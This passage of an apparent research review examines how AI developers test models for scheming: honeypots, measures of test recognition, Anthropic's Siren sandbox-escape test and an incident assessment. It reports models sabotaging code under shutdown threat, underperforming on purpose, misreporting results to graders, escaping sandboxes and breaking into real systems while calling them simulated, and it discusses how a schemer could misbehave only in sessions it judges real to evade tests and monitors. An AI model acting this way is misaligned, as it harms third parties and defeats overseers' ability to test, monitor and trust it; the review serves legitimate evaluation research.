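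But that calculation assumes that the model suspected nothing in every run where it made no comment. AISI also showed the models transcripts in which sabotage was already under way, and when asked afterwards, every model classified all of them as tests. A model may do that only because someone has raised the question, so the share of tests it would recognize unprompted probably lies between 22% and 100%. Depending on where in that range the share falls, the bound on scheming could need only a minor correction or be worthless.

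### When a model takes the bait

DeepMind considers a triggered honeypot more informative than an untriggered one. It says that if a model with no added goal triggers one of its honeypots, this is strong evidence of misalignment. Whether that is true depends on how often a harmless model would appear to do the same.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a hidden goal at 1%. A model with such a goal would sabotage the code in 5% of runs, and a harmless one would appear to do so in 0.1%, because of bugs and grading errors. If the developer runs the test once and sees apparent sabotage, that is strong evidence, raising the chance of a hidden goal to about 34%. But in 1,000 runs, the developer should expect about one such case from a harmless model and about 50 from a scheming one, so a single case of apparent sabotage is evidence that the model is harmless. It could still come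 from a scheming model that sabotages code only about once in 1,000 runs.

Apparent sabotage is common enough that the false-alarm rate matters. AISI's human reviewers rejected every case that its automated grader had flagged. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* also reports many false positives. In one, Gemini left out a test score that would have shown a model crossing a danger threshold, after noting in its reasoning how critical the decision was. A closer reading showed that its instructions allowed it to exclude outliers, that the score was an outlier, and that Gemini disclosed the exclusion in its report.

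A developer could find out how often honest mistakes look like sabotage by giving the model equally difficult code in which it has nothing at stake. If 1,000 runs on monitoring code produce 12 harmful changes and 1,000 on the other code produce 11, ordinary error is enough to explain the result, but it wouldn't be if the other code produced only one. As with randomly placed tempting and dull decoy folders, the developer doesn't have to judge the intent behind any single change.

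Error is one of several rival explanations. In *Gram*, a companion study at DeepMind, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tried to distinguish among the others. Gram is an AI auditor that plays the user and simulates the files and tools used by the model under test. Across 17 scenarios that gave Gemini models an incentive for sabotage, the models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor had instructions to provoke them.

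Lindner and colleagues trace many of these cases to what they call overeagerness, which takes two forms. In one, the model notices that the scenario is fictional and plays the rogue AI that seems to fit the story. In the other, it pursues its assigned goal so hard that it breaks limits the user had taken for granted, which can do real damage even if the model has no hidden goal.

The researchers then had another AI, the investigator, look for causes. It rebuilt a scenario as a fixed test, checked that the misbehavior recurred, and edited the prompt one piece at a time. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing it. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior), the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. Observing a rate as low as 0.2% takes at least 400 or so runs, so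 chance can't explain the drop.

The experiment shows that the threat caused nearly all of the sabotage in this scenario, because nothing else had changed. It doesn't show why, since a model that wanted to survive would stop when the threat disappeared, and so would a model acting out a familiar story about an AI fighting for its life. The investigator also removed phrases that described the model as a powerful AI in a sandbox, and the sabotage rate fell again. Those phrases make the scene more dramatic without changing what the model stands to lose, so their effect fits role-play better than self-preservation.

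Different explanations predict that different edits will work:

| Possible cause | Edit that should reduce the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Remove the danger to the model but keep the dramatic wording |
| Role-play | Make the scenario read less like a story but keep the danger |
| Excessive pursuit of the task | State the limit that the user had left unspoken |
| Misunderstanding | Clarify the instructions |

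The last two edits are weaker evidence than they appear, because a scheming model would also have reason to behave better after someone spelled out the rules, since it could no longer claim to have misunderstood them. The edits work best on a model that misbehaves often enough to measure. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the investigator would need thousands of runs to test each sentence.

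It can also be too easy to accept an innocent explanation. When researchers led OpenAI's o3 model to believe that doing too well on an exam would cause it to lose some of its abilities, it often did badly on purpose. Many transcripts could be read as confusion about what the user wanted, since that was one of the things o3 considered. But when the researchers varied the setup, they found preliminary evidence that o3's concern for keeping its abilities was necessary for the behavior. In a related test, o3 had to grade its own transcripts for deliberate underperformance. It often concluded that it had obviously underperformed, then considered whether it could pass this off as following instructions. Security analysts who ask an employee about a "Payroll" folder also have to judge whether an innocent explanation is true, but they can't repeat the same situation with one detail changed to test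 it.

### Apes, actors and intent

The most thorough criticism of research on AI scheming predates DeepMind's honeypots. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers took this as evidence of real language. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Herbert Terrace, who was training his own chimpanzee, went through hours of video and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

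Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at AISI, accept that models might scheme and that the danger could be grave. But they object that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describe results in language that assumes intent. In one much-cited study, models gave wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge after researchers had instructed or trained them to, so the finding can't be distinguished from models simply following instructions.

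As a simple check, they propose keeping the structure of an experiment and changing the story. Some studies tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming. If wavering is equally common in both experiments, conflicting instructions explain it.

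Their other argument concerns role-play. A good actor can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, without being inclined to hurt people offstage. A model can likewise play many characters, so its behavior in a contrived drama may not predict its behavior elsewhere.

DeepMind's results support part of this criticism. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage fell close to zero when they made the scenarios more realistic and removed the nudges to misbehave, as one would expect if the staging had caused much of it. The honeypots in real code also address several of the criticisms by using ordinary tasks and comparing the same models with and without a goal. The theoretical problem remains, because someone still has to decide whether a harmful change to the code was deliberate.

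A researcher who worked on several of the criticized papers accepted much of the criticism, but thought the need for controls depends on the purpose. They are badly needed for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, since it is trivially easy to instruct a model into any behavior, but someone trying to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules needs only one good counterexample. He also pointed out that the study in which models blackmailed an employee was openly presented as a stress test. Summerfield and colleagues would answer that readers forget such caveats, and that a single case may be a fluke unless someone replicates it.

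The two sides disagree most about whether to use the language of intent. The same researcher argued that the comparison with an actor supports using it. If a model plays characters that have beliefs and desires, then the character that matters most is the helpful assistant, because users meet it nearly every time. Whether that character deceives people is a sensible question, whatever one thinks about the system underneath. Another reader added that deception can't be defined without mentioning beliefs, since it means trying to make others believe something one thinks is false. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree, and accept such terms where an experiment has shown that the model holds an accurate account of the facts while giving a false one.

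Role-play in a honeypot counts as a false alarm if the developer wants to know whether the model has a lasting hidden goal, but not if the developer wants to know whether the model will damage the code, because sabotage does the same damage even when the model is only playing a part. A DeepMind researcher has said he is unsure how different being ready to play a misaligned character is from being close to misaligned. He also considers it a form of misalignment if a few trigger phrases can change a model's behavior so much, since nobody can keep all such phrases out of people's prompts.

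## Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

A clean honeypot result is reassuring only if the model took the honeypot for real work. Researchers who measure recognition know which sessions were tests because they staged them, which gives them an advantage over people who run decoys. But they can't look up whether the model thought a session was a test while it was working, or whether that belief changed what it did.

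### Real sessions with a test at the end

Early attempts to disguise tests mostly involved editing the wording. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily recognized a well-known scheming test and that edits made only a modest difference. It concludes that a tester would have to remove deep cues in the test's style and structure.

*LURE* (Live-Usage Replay Evaluations; Ivanov and Africa, 2026) starts from realistic sessions instead. The tester takes the record of an AI agent at work, replays it to the model, and adds the test prompt at the end. For example, a model might be most of the way through an ordinary programming job when it gets a request that gives it a chance to weaken a safety program. Ivanov and Africa built versions for scheming, sabotage of AI safety work, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

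The LURE paper measures realism by counting how often the model mentions that it might be in a test, and by asking a second model, the judge, to estimate the probability that a transcript comes from a test. It validates these measures on a large set of transcripts from both tests and real deployment. The LURE tests were much harder to tell from deployment than widely used benchmarks or automatically generated tests, and could be nearly as realistic as actual conversations with users.

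The tester still has to invent the last request, which may give the test away by changing the subject abruptly or offering a suspiciously good opportunity. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that needs no invented request. OpenAI runs a new model on contexts from real use, counts how often it misbehaves, and uses that rate to predict the rate after release. It can later check the prediction against what happened, which is a stronger test of realism than a judge's opinion. However, a sample of ordinary conversations may never include a good chance to sabotage safety research. OpenAI also measures misbehavior the same way before and after release, so both rates would omit any misbehavior that the graders can't recognize.

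### Remarks, questions and pairs

Researchers measure recognition by counting a model's unprompted remarks that it is being tested, by asking it whether a single transcript is a test, or by showing it two transcripts and asking which one is the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods. Its tests simulated an AI research assistant inside Anthropic with opportunities to sabotage safety research, and it compared them with records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

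Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. Even when a model's reasoning is visible, the model may not mention its suspicion there. Ivanov has observed that the countermeasures in Petri, a free program that simulates users and tools for such tests, are good at reducing remarks about being tested, but models still recognize the tests when asked. A tester who edits a scenario until the remarks stop may therefore still have a scenario that the model recognizes as a test.

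A model may suspect a test without saying so, and evaluators can ask it directly. But, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question is itself a sign of a test. Evaluators therefore need to compare the answers with those from real sessions, some of which the model will also call tests. When Souly and colleagues reran ordinary AISI programming tasks in their simulator, models called the simulated and real sessions tests at similar rates, but called the sabotage scenarios tests much more often.

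The pairwise comparison showed the same pattern. On ordinary tasks, the best model identified the simulated session only 62% of the time, and most did slightly worse than chance. On sabotage scenarios, models could "reliably" distinguish tests from real use, according to AISI's summary. Their explanations usually cited the scenarios' sensitivity and high stakes.

Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by a fake-looking environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. They had mostly removed the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but it is less of a problem if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. Their comparison can't show whether it would be, because AISI's staff were doing ordinary programming, not retraining Claude. A fairer comparison would pair the tests with real safety work inside an AI company. Anthropic uses a similar measure,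 which pairs tests with real sessions and counts how often a judge model mistakes the test for real use. It also finds suitable real sessions hard to get.

The pairwise method tells a model that one of two transcripts is a test, which makes the test much easier to spot than if the model saw it alone. When a reader asked whether DeepMind's researchers had tried this method on their honeypots in real code, one replied that they hadn't, and that the method's result should count as a "potentially loose" upper bound on awareness.

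A simple calculation shows how often a model will think it is in a test. Suppose the model's level of suspicion varies from session to session, following one bell curve for tests and another of equal width for real sessions. When shown a test and a real session together, the model picks the one that raises more suspicion as the test. When asked about a single session, it answers "test" if its suspicion is above a level that 5% of real sessions reach. It remarks unprompted that it may be in a test only if its suspicion is above a level that one real session in 1,000 reaches.

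| Pairs judged correctly | Tests it identifies when asked | Tests it remarks on |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 57% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 58% |

The same ability can produce a score of 90%, 57% or 10%, so a low rate of remarks doesn't contradict a high pairwise score.

But a careful schemer only needs to find some sessions that are clearly real and misbehave in those, which doesn't require identifying tests. If it misbehaves in only one test in 1,000, it could still misbehave in 10% of real sessions in the middle row of the table, but in only 0.4% in the top row. The pairwise score is the more relevant measure for this kind of adversary, and the rate of remarks could be dangerously reassuring.

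### Whether suspicion makes a model behave better or worse

Testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarizes a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and gives evidence for this worry. Covert harmful behavior rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. The Gemini models in DeepMind's simulated audits also usually acted more safely when they recognized a test, but sometimes, as in the honeypots, they misbehaved because they thought the test called for it.

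A short formula gives the resulting error. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model takes for tests, and *f* the share of real sessions that it takes for tests. Let *b* be how often it misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and *a* how often it does so when it thinks the session is real. If *a* and *b* depend only on what the model thinks, then

measured rate − real rate = (r − f) × (b − a)

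Suppose a model recognizes half of all tests, mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, and misbehaves in 2% of sessions it thinks are real. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the tester measures a rate of 1%, while the rate in real sessions is 1.9%. If it misbehaves in 6% of the sessions it suspects are tests, perhaps because it thinks the tester wants it to, the tester measures 4%, while the rate in real sessions is 2.2%. The tester can't correct the measured rate without knowing how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

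The error disappears if either bracket is zero. LURE tries to make the first bracket zero by making tests and real sessions equally suspicious. Ivanov has said he wouldn't much mind if models expected tests all the time, as long as they couldn't tell tests from real sessions. The second bracket is zero if suspicion doesn't change behavior. When Ivanov made his own benchmark less realistic, the models behaved the same, although he notes that a similar experiment elsewhere found a change. People who know about decoys are no more predictable. In the Tularosa study, the warning reduced one kind of alarm and increased another.

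In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) found models that lied more under test-like conditions. They took 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each seven times in a casual style, and the researchers kept the version that a probe scored as most like real use. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a model as it reads a prompt. Other models then judged the answers to the original and rewritten prompts.

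| Model | Deceptive, original | Deceptive, rewritten | Honest, original | Honest, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 55% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 55% | 6% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 26% | 6% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% | 70% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 76% | 13% | 15% |

On average, deceptive answers fell by 25.49 percentage points, while honest answers rose by 12.63 and refusals by 12.82. (The paper's summary credits Claude Opus 4.1 with the largest fall in deception, but the falls for Llama and Gemini were larger.)

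The numbers are less informative than they look, because the rewriting often changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. Claude stayed in character and made up technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended honesty. A model that writes lies for a character but advises real people against lying hasn't necessarily noticed a test. It may just be responding to a different task. The researchers could have separated these explanations by making the wording casual but keeping the role-play.

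The probe may be detecting a prompt's format rather than whether it is a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained similar probes on a smaller Llama model to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. When she had real users' messages rewritten in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on a more balanced mixture cut that to 7.2%. But the retrained probe flagged none of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks, so it may have learned to recognize her particular datasets. Xiong and colleagues told the rewriter to remove labels and lists, so the rewritten prompts' higher scores may largely reflect formatting. Even so, only 26% of them passed the probe's threshold for real use, up from 15% before rewriting.

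### A model with a known reaction to tests

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) describes a model organism for test recognition. The researchers trained a model on documents stating that it writes type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data to expect) during tests but not in real use. The documents also described a cue that always means a test. Further training reinforced the habit. Because the researchers had created this difference, they knew the model should write fewer type hints if it believed it was deployed.

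They then steered the model, adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. This suppressed the test behavior even when the cue was present. They had derived the numbers from the original model, before it learned the habit, so they can't simply have found a way to turn off type hints. A tester could plausibly do the same with a model that learned to react to tests without being deliberately trained to.

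The tester wouldn't have the right answer to compare against. If steering makes an ordinary model commit more sabotage, it may have exposed how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, or it may have damaged the model's judgment. Adding random numbers of the same size would help distinguish the two, since they should also cause any general damage. Type hints are also a harmless habit that the training documents described openly. A model that had learned on its own to hide something from testers might represent tests differently inside, and steering might then not work.

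### Why a stronger model might not be fooled

A pairwise score near 50% means that a particular model, with particular prompts, couldn't find a difference, though one may still exist. Souly and colleagues put little work into their prompts and gave the models no list of clues to look for. They expect more capable models to recognize their scenarios more easily. A tester could better estimate how much is left to find by training a model on labeled examples of both kinds, but this wouldn't reveal clues that only a later model can use.

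Results from a weaker judge are especially hard to apply to the model being tested. The judge may miss that a simulated server replies too quickly or that two files give inconsistent dates, even though the tested model notices both. The tested model may also know what its developer's real projects look like. Testers therefore have to repeat the measurement with each new model, but a model that is concealing something would have reason to answer badly on purpose.

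It is also easier to have a model read a transcript of a test than to put it through the test. During a test, an agent can check its surroundings by looking up a website, timing a reply or inspecting a security certificate, though it may still draw the wrong conclusion about whether it is being tested. Ivanov finds that agent tests are harder to make realistic than chat tests, and that those involving the internet or a computer screen are harder still.

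### When a model takes the real world for a test

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. The assessment concentrates on three of the incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

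In July, Anthropic described these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September, and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

The investigators re-examined the records using four methods. They read the models' written reasoning, looked at internal activity with interpretability tools, stopped the transcripts at various points to ask the model questions, and replayed key moments after editing the evidence. The edited replays distinguish the three models most clearly.

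| Model | Edit to the record | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but continued about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the target was live on the public internet | It always dropped its original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated one |
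| Research model | A real company's name replaced by an invented one | It backed off in none, instead of 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | It acted against the target in 67%, instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, mostly by only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | It never acted |

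Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but apparently assumed it was part of the exercise, so its behavior changed in response to evidence about permission but not evidence about what was real. When the investigators asked who had authorized the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had. The research model tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it recognized a real company. Judging by the 5.5%, it was probably lucky to stop when it did.

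Mythos 5 is the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic attributes its conduct to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which it read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence alone, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged in its reasoning that the systems were real for only 1% of its actions.

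That gap probably overstates the bias. The investigators asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself and didn't do so for 27% of its actions. The copies also lacked the earlier context, which included a false assurance that there was no internet access. Neither difference fully explains the gap, since the model described real evidence as simulated in 72% of cases. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that its answer was private (27% versus 13%), which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

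The interpretability tools gave weaker evidence. Of the 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, 44 showed an internal signal that the environment was real. But the tool behind these signals can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats its readings as inconclusive. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, but they did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

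The model's stated belief that nothing was real also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless acts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about half when that reasoning was removed.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. This time the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what the rates imply for real systems. The rates are evidence about *b* in the formula above, which is how often a model misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test. How much harm this misbehavior does in real use depends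 on *f*, how often the model mistakes real work for a test. Researchers could estimate *f* from the real sessions they already collect for comparison, though few of those resemble a hacking exercise that has accidentally reached the internet.

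## Anthropic's Siren test and its honeytoken trial

Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems after a configuration mistake connected their exercises to the internet. Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November 2026, deliberately recreates this kind of mistake. It gives a model a routine job inside a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks the model can reach, and leaves a weakness in those limits. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that the test is meant to find out what models do when they leave a sandbox, and why. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

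### Something useful out of bounds

Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes. In each scenario, the model gets an ordinary software development or operations task, and something outside the sandbox, such as a password, a file or a simulated internet service, would make the task easier. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. Most scenarios also contain a "tempter", text that encourages the model to go further, such as a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure or an instruction to search thoroughly. Each weak sandbox runs inside a stronger one, so a model that escapes the weak one still can't reach anything real.

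*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these ingredients combine into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Anthropic ran the scenarios on Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and on the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with the released products' safeguards switched off. All six models faced the same scenarios, so differences between them can't come from one model having drawn easier scenarios, as they can when another AI improvises each test.

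Siren is more like an ordinary decoy than DeepMind's honeypots are, because the model has no work to do outside the sandbox and software can detect when it leaves.

### Three outcomes, three scores

Siren's results distinguish three outcomes, which 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, sets out:

- **Reaching outside:** the model accesses something beyond the sandbox, or tries to.
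- **Use:** the model makes use of what it found there.
- **Misaligned use:** the model uses it without reasonable justification. Faisal's wording is that no reasonable reading of the task allowed the use.

The four newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but made misaligned use of what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

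So the newest models usually reached outside without making misaligned use of what they found. Dividing one range by the other puts such use at between 2% and 8% of the scenarios in which they reached outside. For Mythos 5 the share was at least 26%, which is the figure if it reached outside in every scenario.

The choice of outcome changes the score as much as it did for the "Payroll" folder. If a model reaches outside the sandbox in 250 of 1,000 scenarios and makes misaligned use of what it finds in ten of them, an alarm on the sandbox boundary would go off 250 times. Its precision is 100% if every crossing counts as a correct alarm, and 4% if only misaligned use does.

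Whether a use counts as misaligned depends on what the task allowed, not on the model's intent, so a model that badly misread its instructions can get the same grade as one that knowingly ignored them.

### Judging justification

A tripwire is enough to detect that a model reached outside, but a judge, human or AI, has to decide whether it had a good reason by reading the instructions and the session record and working out what the instructions permitted. When misaligned use is rare, the score can depend as much on the judge as on the model.

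Suppose a model uses outside material in 60 of 1,700 scenarios, and 20 of those uses are truly unjustified, a rate of 1.2%. A lenient judge who excuses half of the 20 would report 0.6%. A strict judge who counts all 20 as unjustified, plus a quarter of the 40 justified uses, would report 1.8%, three times the lenient score for the same behavior.

The differences among the newest models are about that size. If each model went through each scenario once, 0.6% is about ten scenarios and 1.6% about 27, so a few debatable verdicts could change which model looks best. Choosing between these models on this score would be unwise without knowing how often the judge agrees with independent reviewers. Those reviewers should also read some sessions that the judge passed, because checking only the ones it failed won't show whether it is too lenient.

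A model's explanations can also mislead reviewers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reviewing sessions from a different set of honeypots, in which an automated grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. From the model's account, the grader seemed to be malfunctioning, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code and that the grader was right. A reviewer who relied on the model's explanations would have overturned correct verdicts.

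The improvement since Mythos 5 might therefore partly reflect newer models explaining themselves better, which could lead a judge who reads the explanations to excuse more of what they do. A separate Anthropic evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios makes this unlikely to be the main reason. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of cases, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Whether a model used outside material is mostly a question of fact, and that rate also fell, by a factor of about eight to 13.

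### Whether the lure creates the behavior

A honeypot is supposed to reveal what a model is already inclined to do. A strong enough lure, or vague enough instructions, may instead produce behavior that would not have occurred otherwise. Anthropic examined this by varying the wording and tools and measuring how often models reached outside.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
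| Remove wording that put the model in charge of its machine, or that asked for a thorough search and a list of the places checked | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Add a tool for reporting problems with the sandbox | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its limits | Fell by 68% to 96% of the original rate |

Pressure made little difference, which is somewhat surprising, since people cut corners when a deadline is urgent. Wording mattered when a model could take it as permission or as a request to look everywhere. A model told that it has broad authority over a machine may conclude that the sandbox boundary doesn't apply to it, much as the vulnerability scanner had permission to open every folder on the network.

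To that extent, the rates of 21% to 32% depend on the test's wording as well as on the models. Suppose a model reaches outside in 35% of scenarios that contain such text and 10% of those that don't. Its overall rate is 30% if 80% of the scenarios contain the text, but 15% if only 20% do. The test's designers choose that proportion, and there is no natural value for them to use.

The effect of the rules supports the same conclusion. One rule told the model to stop and say so when the task needed something it hadn't been given. When the newest models were told about the sandbox and its rules, they reached outside it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Most of the original crossings therefore seem to have depended on unclear limits. As with DeepMind's edited prompts, though, the drop doesn't prove that the earlier crossings were innocent.

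The crossings that remain are more informative about the model, because it can no longer have assumed that nobody minded. A developer should probably give more weight to the 2% than to the 32% when judging whether a model respects limits, but the 32% is more useful for predicting what will happen when customers write careless instructions. In the anonymous commentary *When an agent can escape...*, claudenews (2026) argues that the temptation in Siren resembles the one agents meet at work, where a password is missing, the task is stuck and something nearby would solve the problem. That seems right, because many people will tell an agent that it has full control of a machine without thinking about what counts as part of that machine.

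Without the reporting tool, a model that notices a weakness can exploit it or leave it alone, and leaving it alone may mean failing the task. The tool adds the option of reporting the weakness. If a model then stops reaching outside the boundary, that suggests it had only been trying to finish the task, though it could also be responding to the reminder that someone cares about the boundary. Offering a different tool, unrelated to security, would help separate these explanations.

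Anthropic also tested auto mode, a feature of many of its products that checks an agent's actions before they run. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1%, or about two of 1,700 scenarios, in Mythos 5. If the scenarios are independent, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. They are likely not independent, since some 65 scenarios share each sandbox, and in that case the true rate could be higher.

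### Better behavior or better recognition

Anthropic has not determined why the newer models do better. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think training on examples and on tasks with boundaries may have helped, but that other factors remain to be sorted out. One possible factor is that newer models are more likely to recognize a test, which Anthropic cautions may be making them more careful, according to claudenews.

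Evidence from other tests shows that the concern is reasonable. peralice added a line to a honeypot's prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

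cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that Anthropic published for three of the models that Siren tested. In its automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal activity connected suspicion of a test to something it did. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this suspicion changes behavior, or in which direction. A reader who learns that a model suspected 43% of tests still can't correct the results for it.

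A rough calculation shows how much recognition would be needed to explain the whole improvement in Siren. Assume that Mythos 5.2 would misuse outside material as often as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did. If it recognized a share *r* of the scenarios, its measured rate would be

measured rate = 25.8% × (1 − r)

With *r* at 43%, the measured rate would be 14.7%. The model would have to recognize 94% of the scenarios to bring the rate down to 1.6%, and 98% to bring it down to 0.6%. Recognition at the level found in the audits could therefore explain part of the improvement, but far from all of it.

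There are two problems with this argument. First, Siren may be easier to recognize than the audits, since a weak sandbox with a useful password just outside it is an odd coincidence, and 94% is possible for a strong model. Second, suspicion may have affected the old and new models in opposite ways. Mythos 5 behaved recklessly in the hacking exercises while describing its surroundings as simulated. If it did the same in Siren, its 25.8% may be higher than its rate would be on systems it thought were real. A newer model that becomes careful when it suspects a test would have a lower rate in Siren than on such systems. Some real improvement still seems likely, but the gap between 25.8% and 0.6% may be larger than the difference in how the models behave in real work.

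The obvious experiment is to repeat some of Siren's scenarios with peralice's extra line. If misaligned use is already near zero, it can't fall much further, so the experimenters would do better to measure how often the model reaches outside, which is common enough for a drop to show. A large drop would show that the model's restraint depends on what it believes about the test. No change would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that being tested doesn't affect the model's behavior or that the model had already recognized this test.

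### Why the rates are not real-world probabilities

Anthropic stresses that Siren measures behavior under deliberately tempting conditions and doesn't estimate how often agents escape in real use. For that, one would also need to know how often the conditions occur:

escapes per session = share of sessions with an opening and a lure × chance of reaching outside in such a session

Siren gives a value for the second factor, but only for its own mix of lures. If one real session in 10,000 has a faulty sandbox with something useful beyond it, and the model reaches outside in 25% of those sessions, it does so in one session in 40,000 overall. If one session in 100 has such a sandbox, the model reaches outside in one in 400. Companies know little about the first factor because they generally fix the faults they know about.

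Searching records of actual sessions is another way to answer the question, but it can also miss things. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and other internal work. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

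Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but it isn't comparable to Siren's 21% to 32%. Nearly all of those transcripts presumably offered no way out, and the search was for serious break-ins, whereas Siren counts a model that merely tries to look. The search could also have missed incidents, since an earlier one, over about 141,000 transcripts, found three and missed the records that contained the fourth. All of these transcripts are weak evidence about customers, whose sandboxes and instructions are different.

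### Honeytokens in 1,753 replayed sessions

In December 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used Siren to test a defense. *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (Anthropic, 2026) describes planting honeytokens where an agent has no reason to go, and using them both to raise an alarm and to stop the agent.

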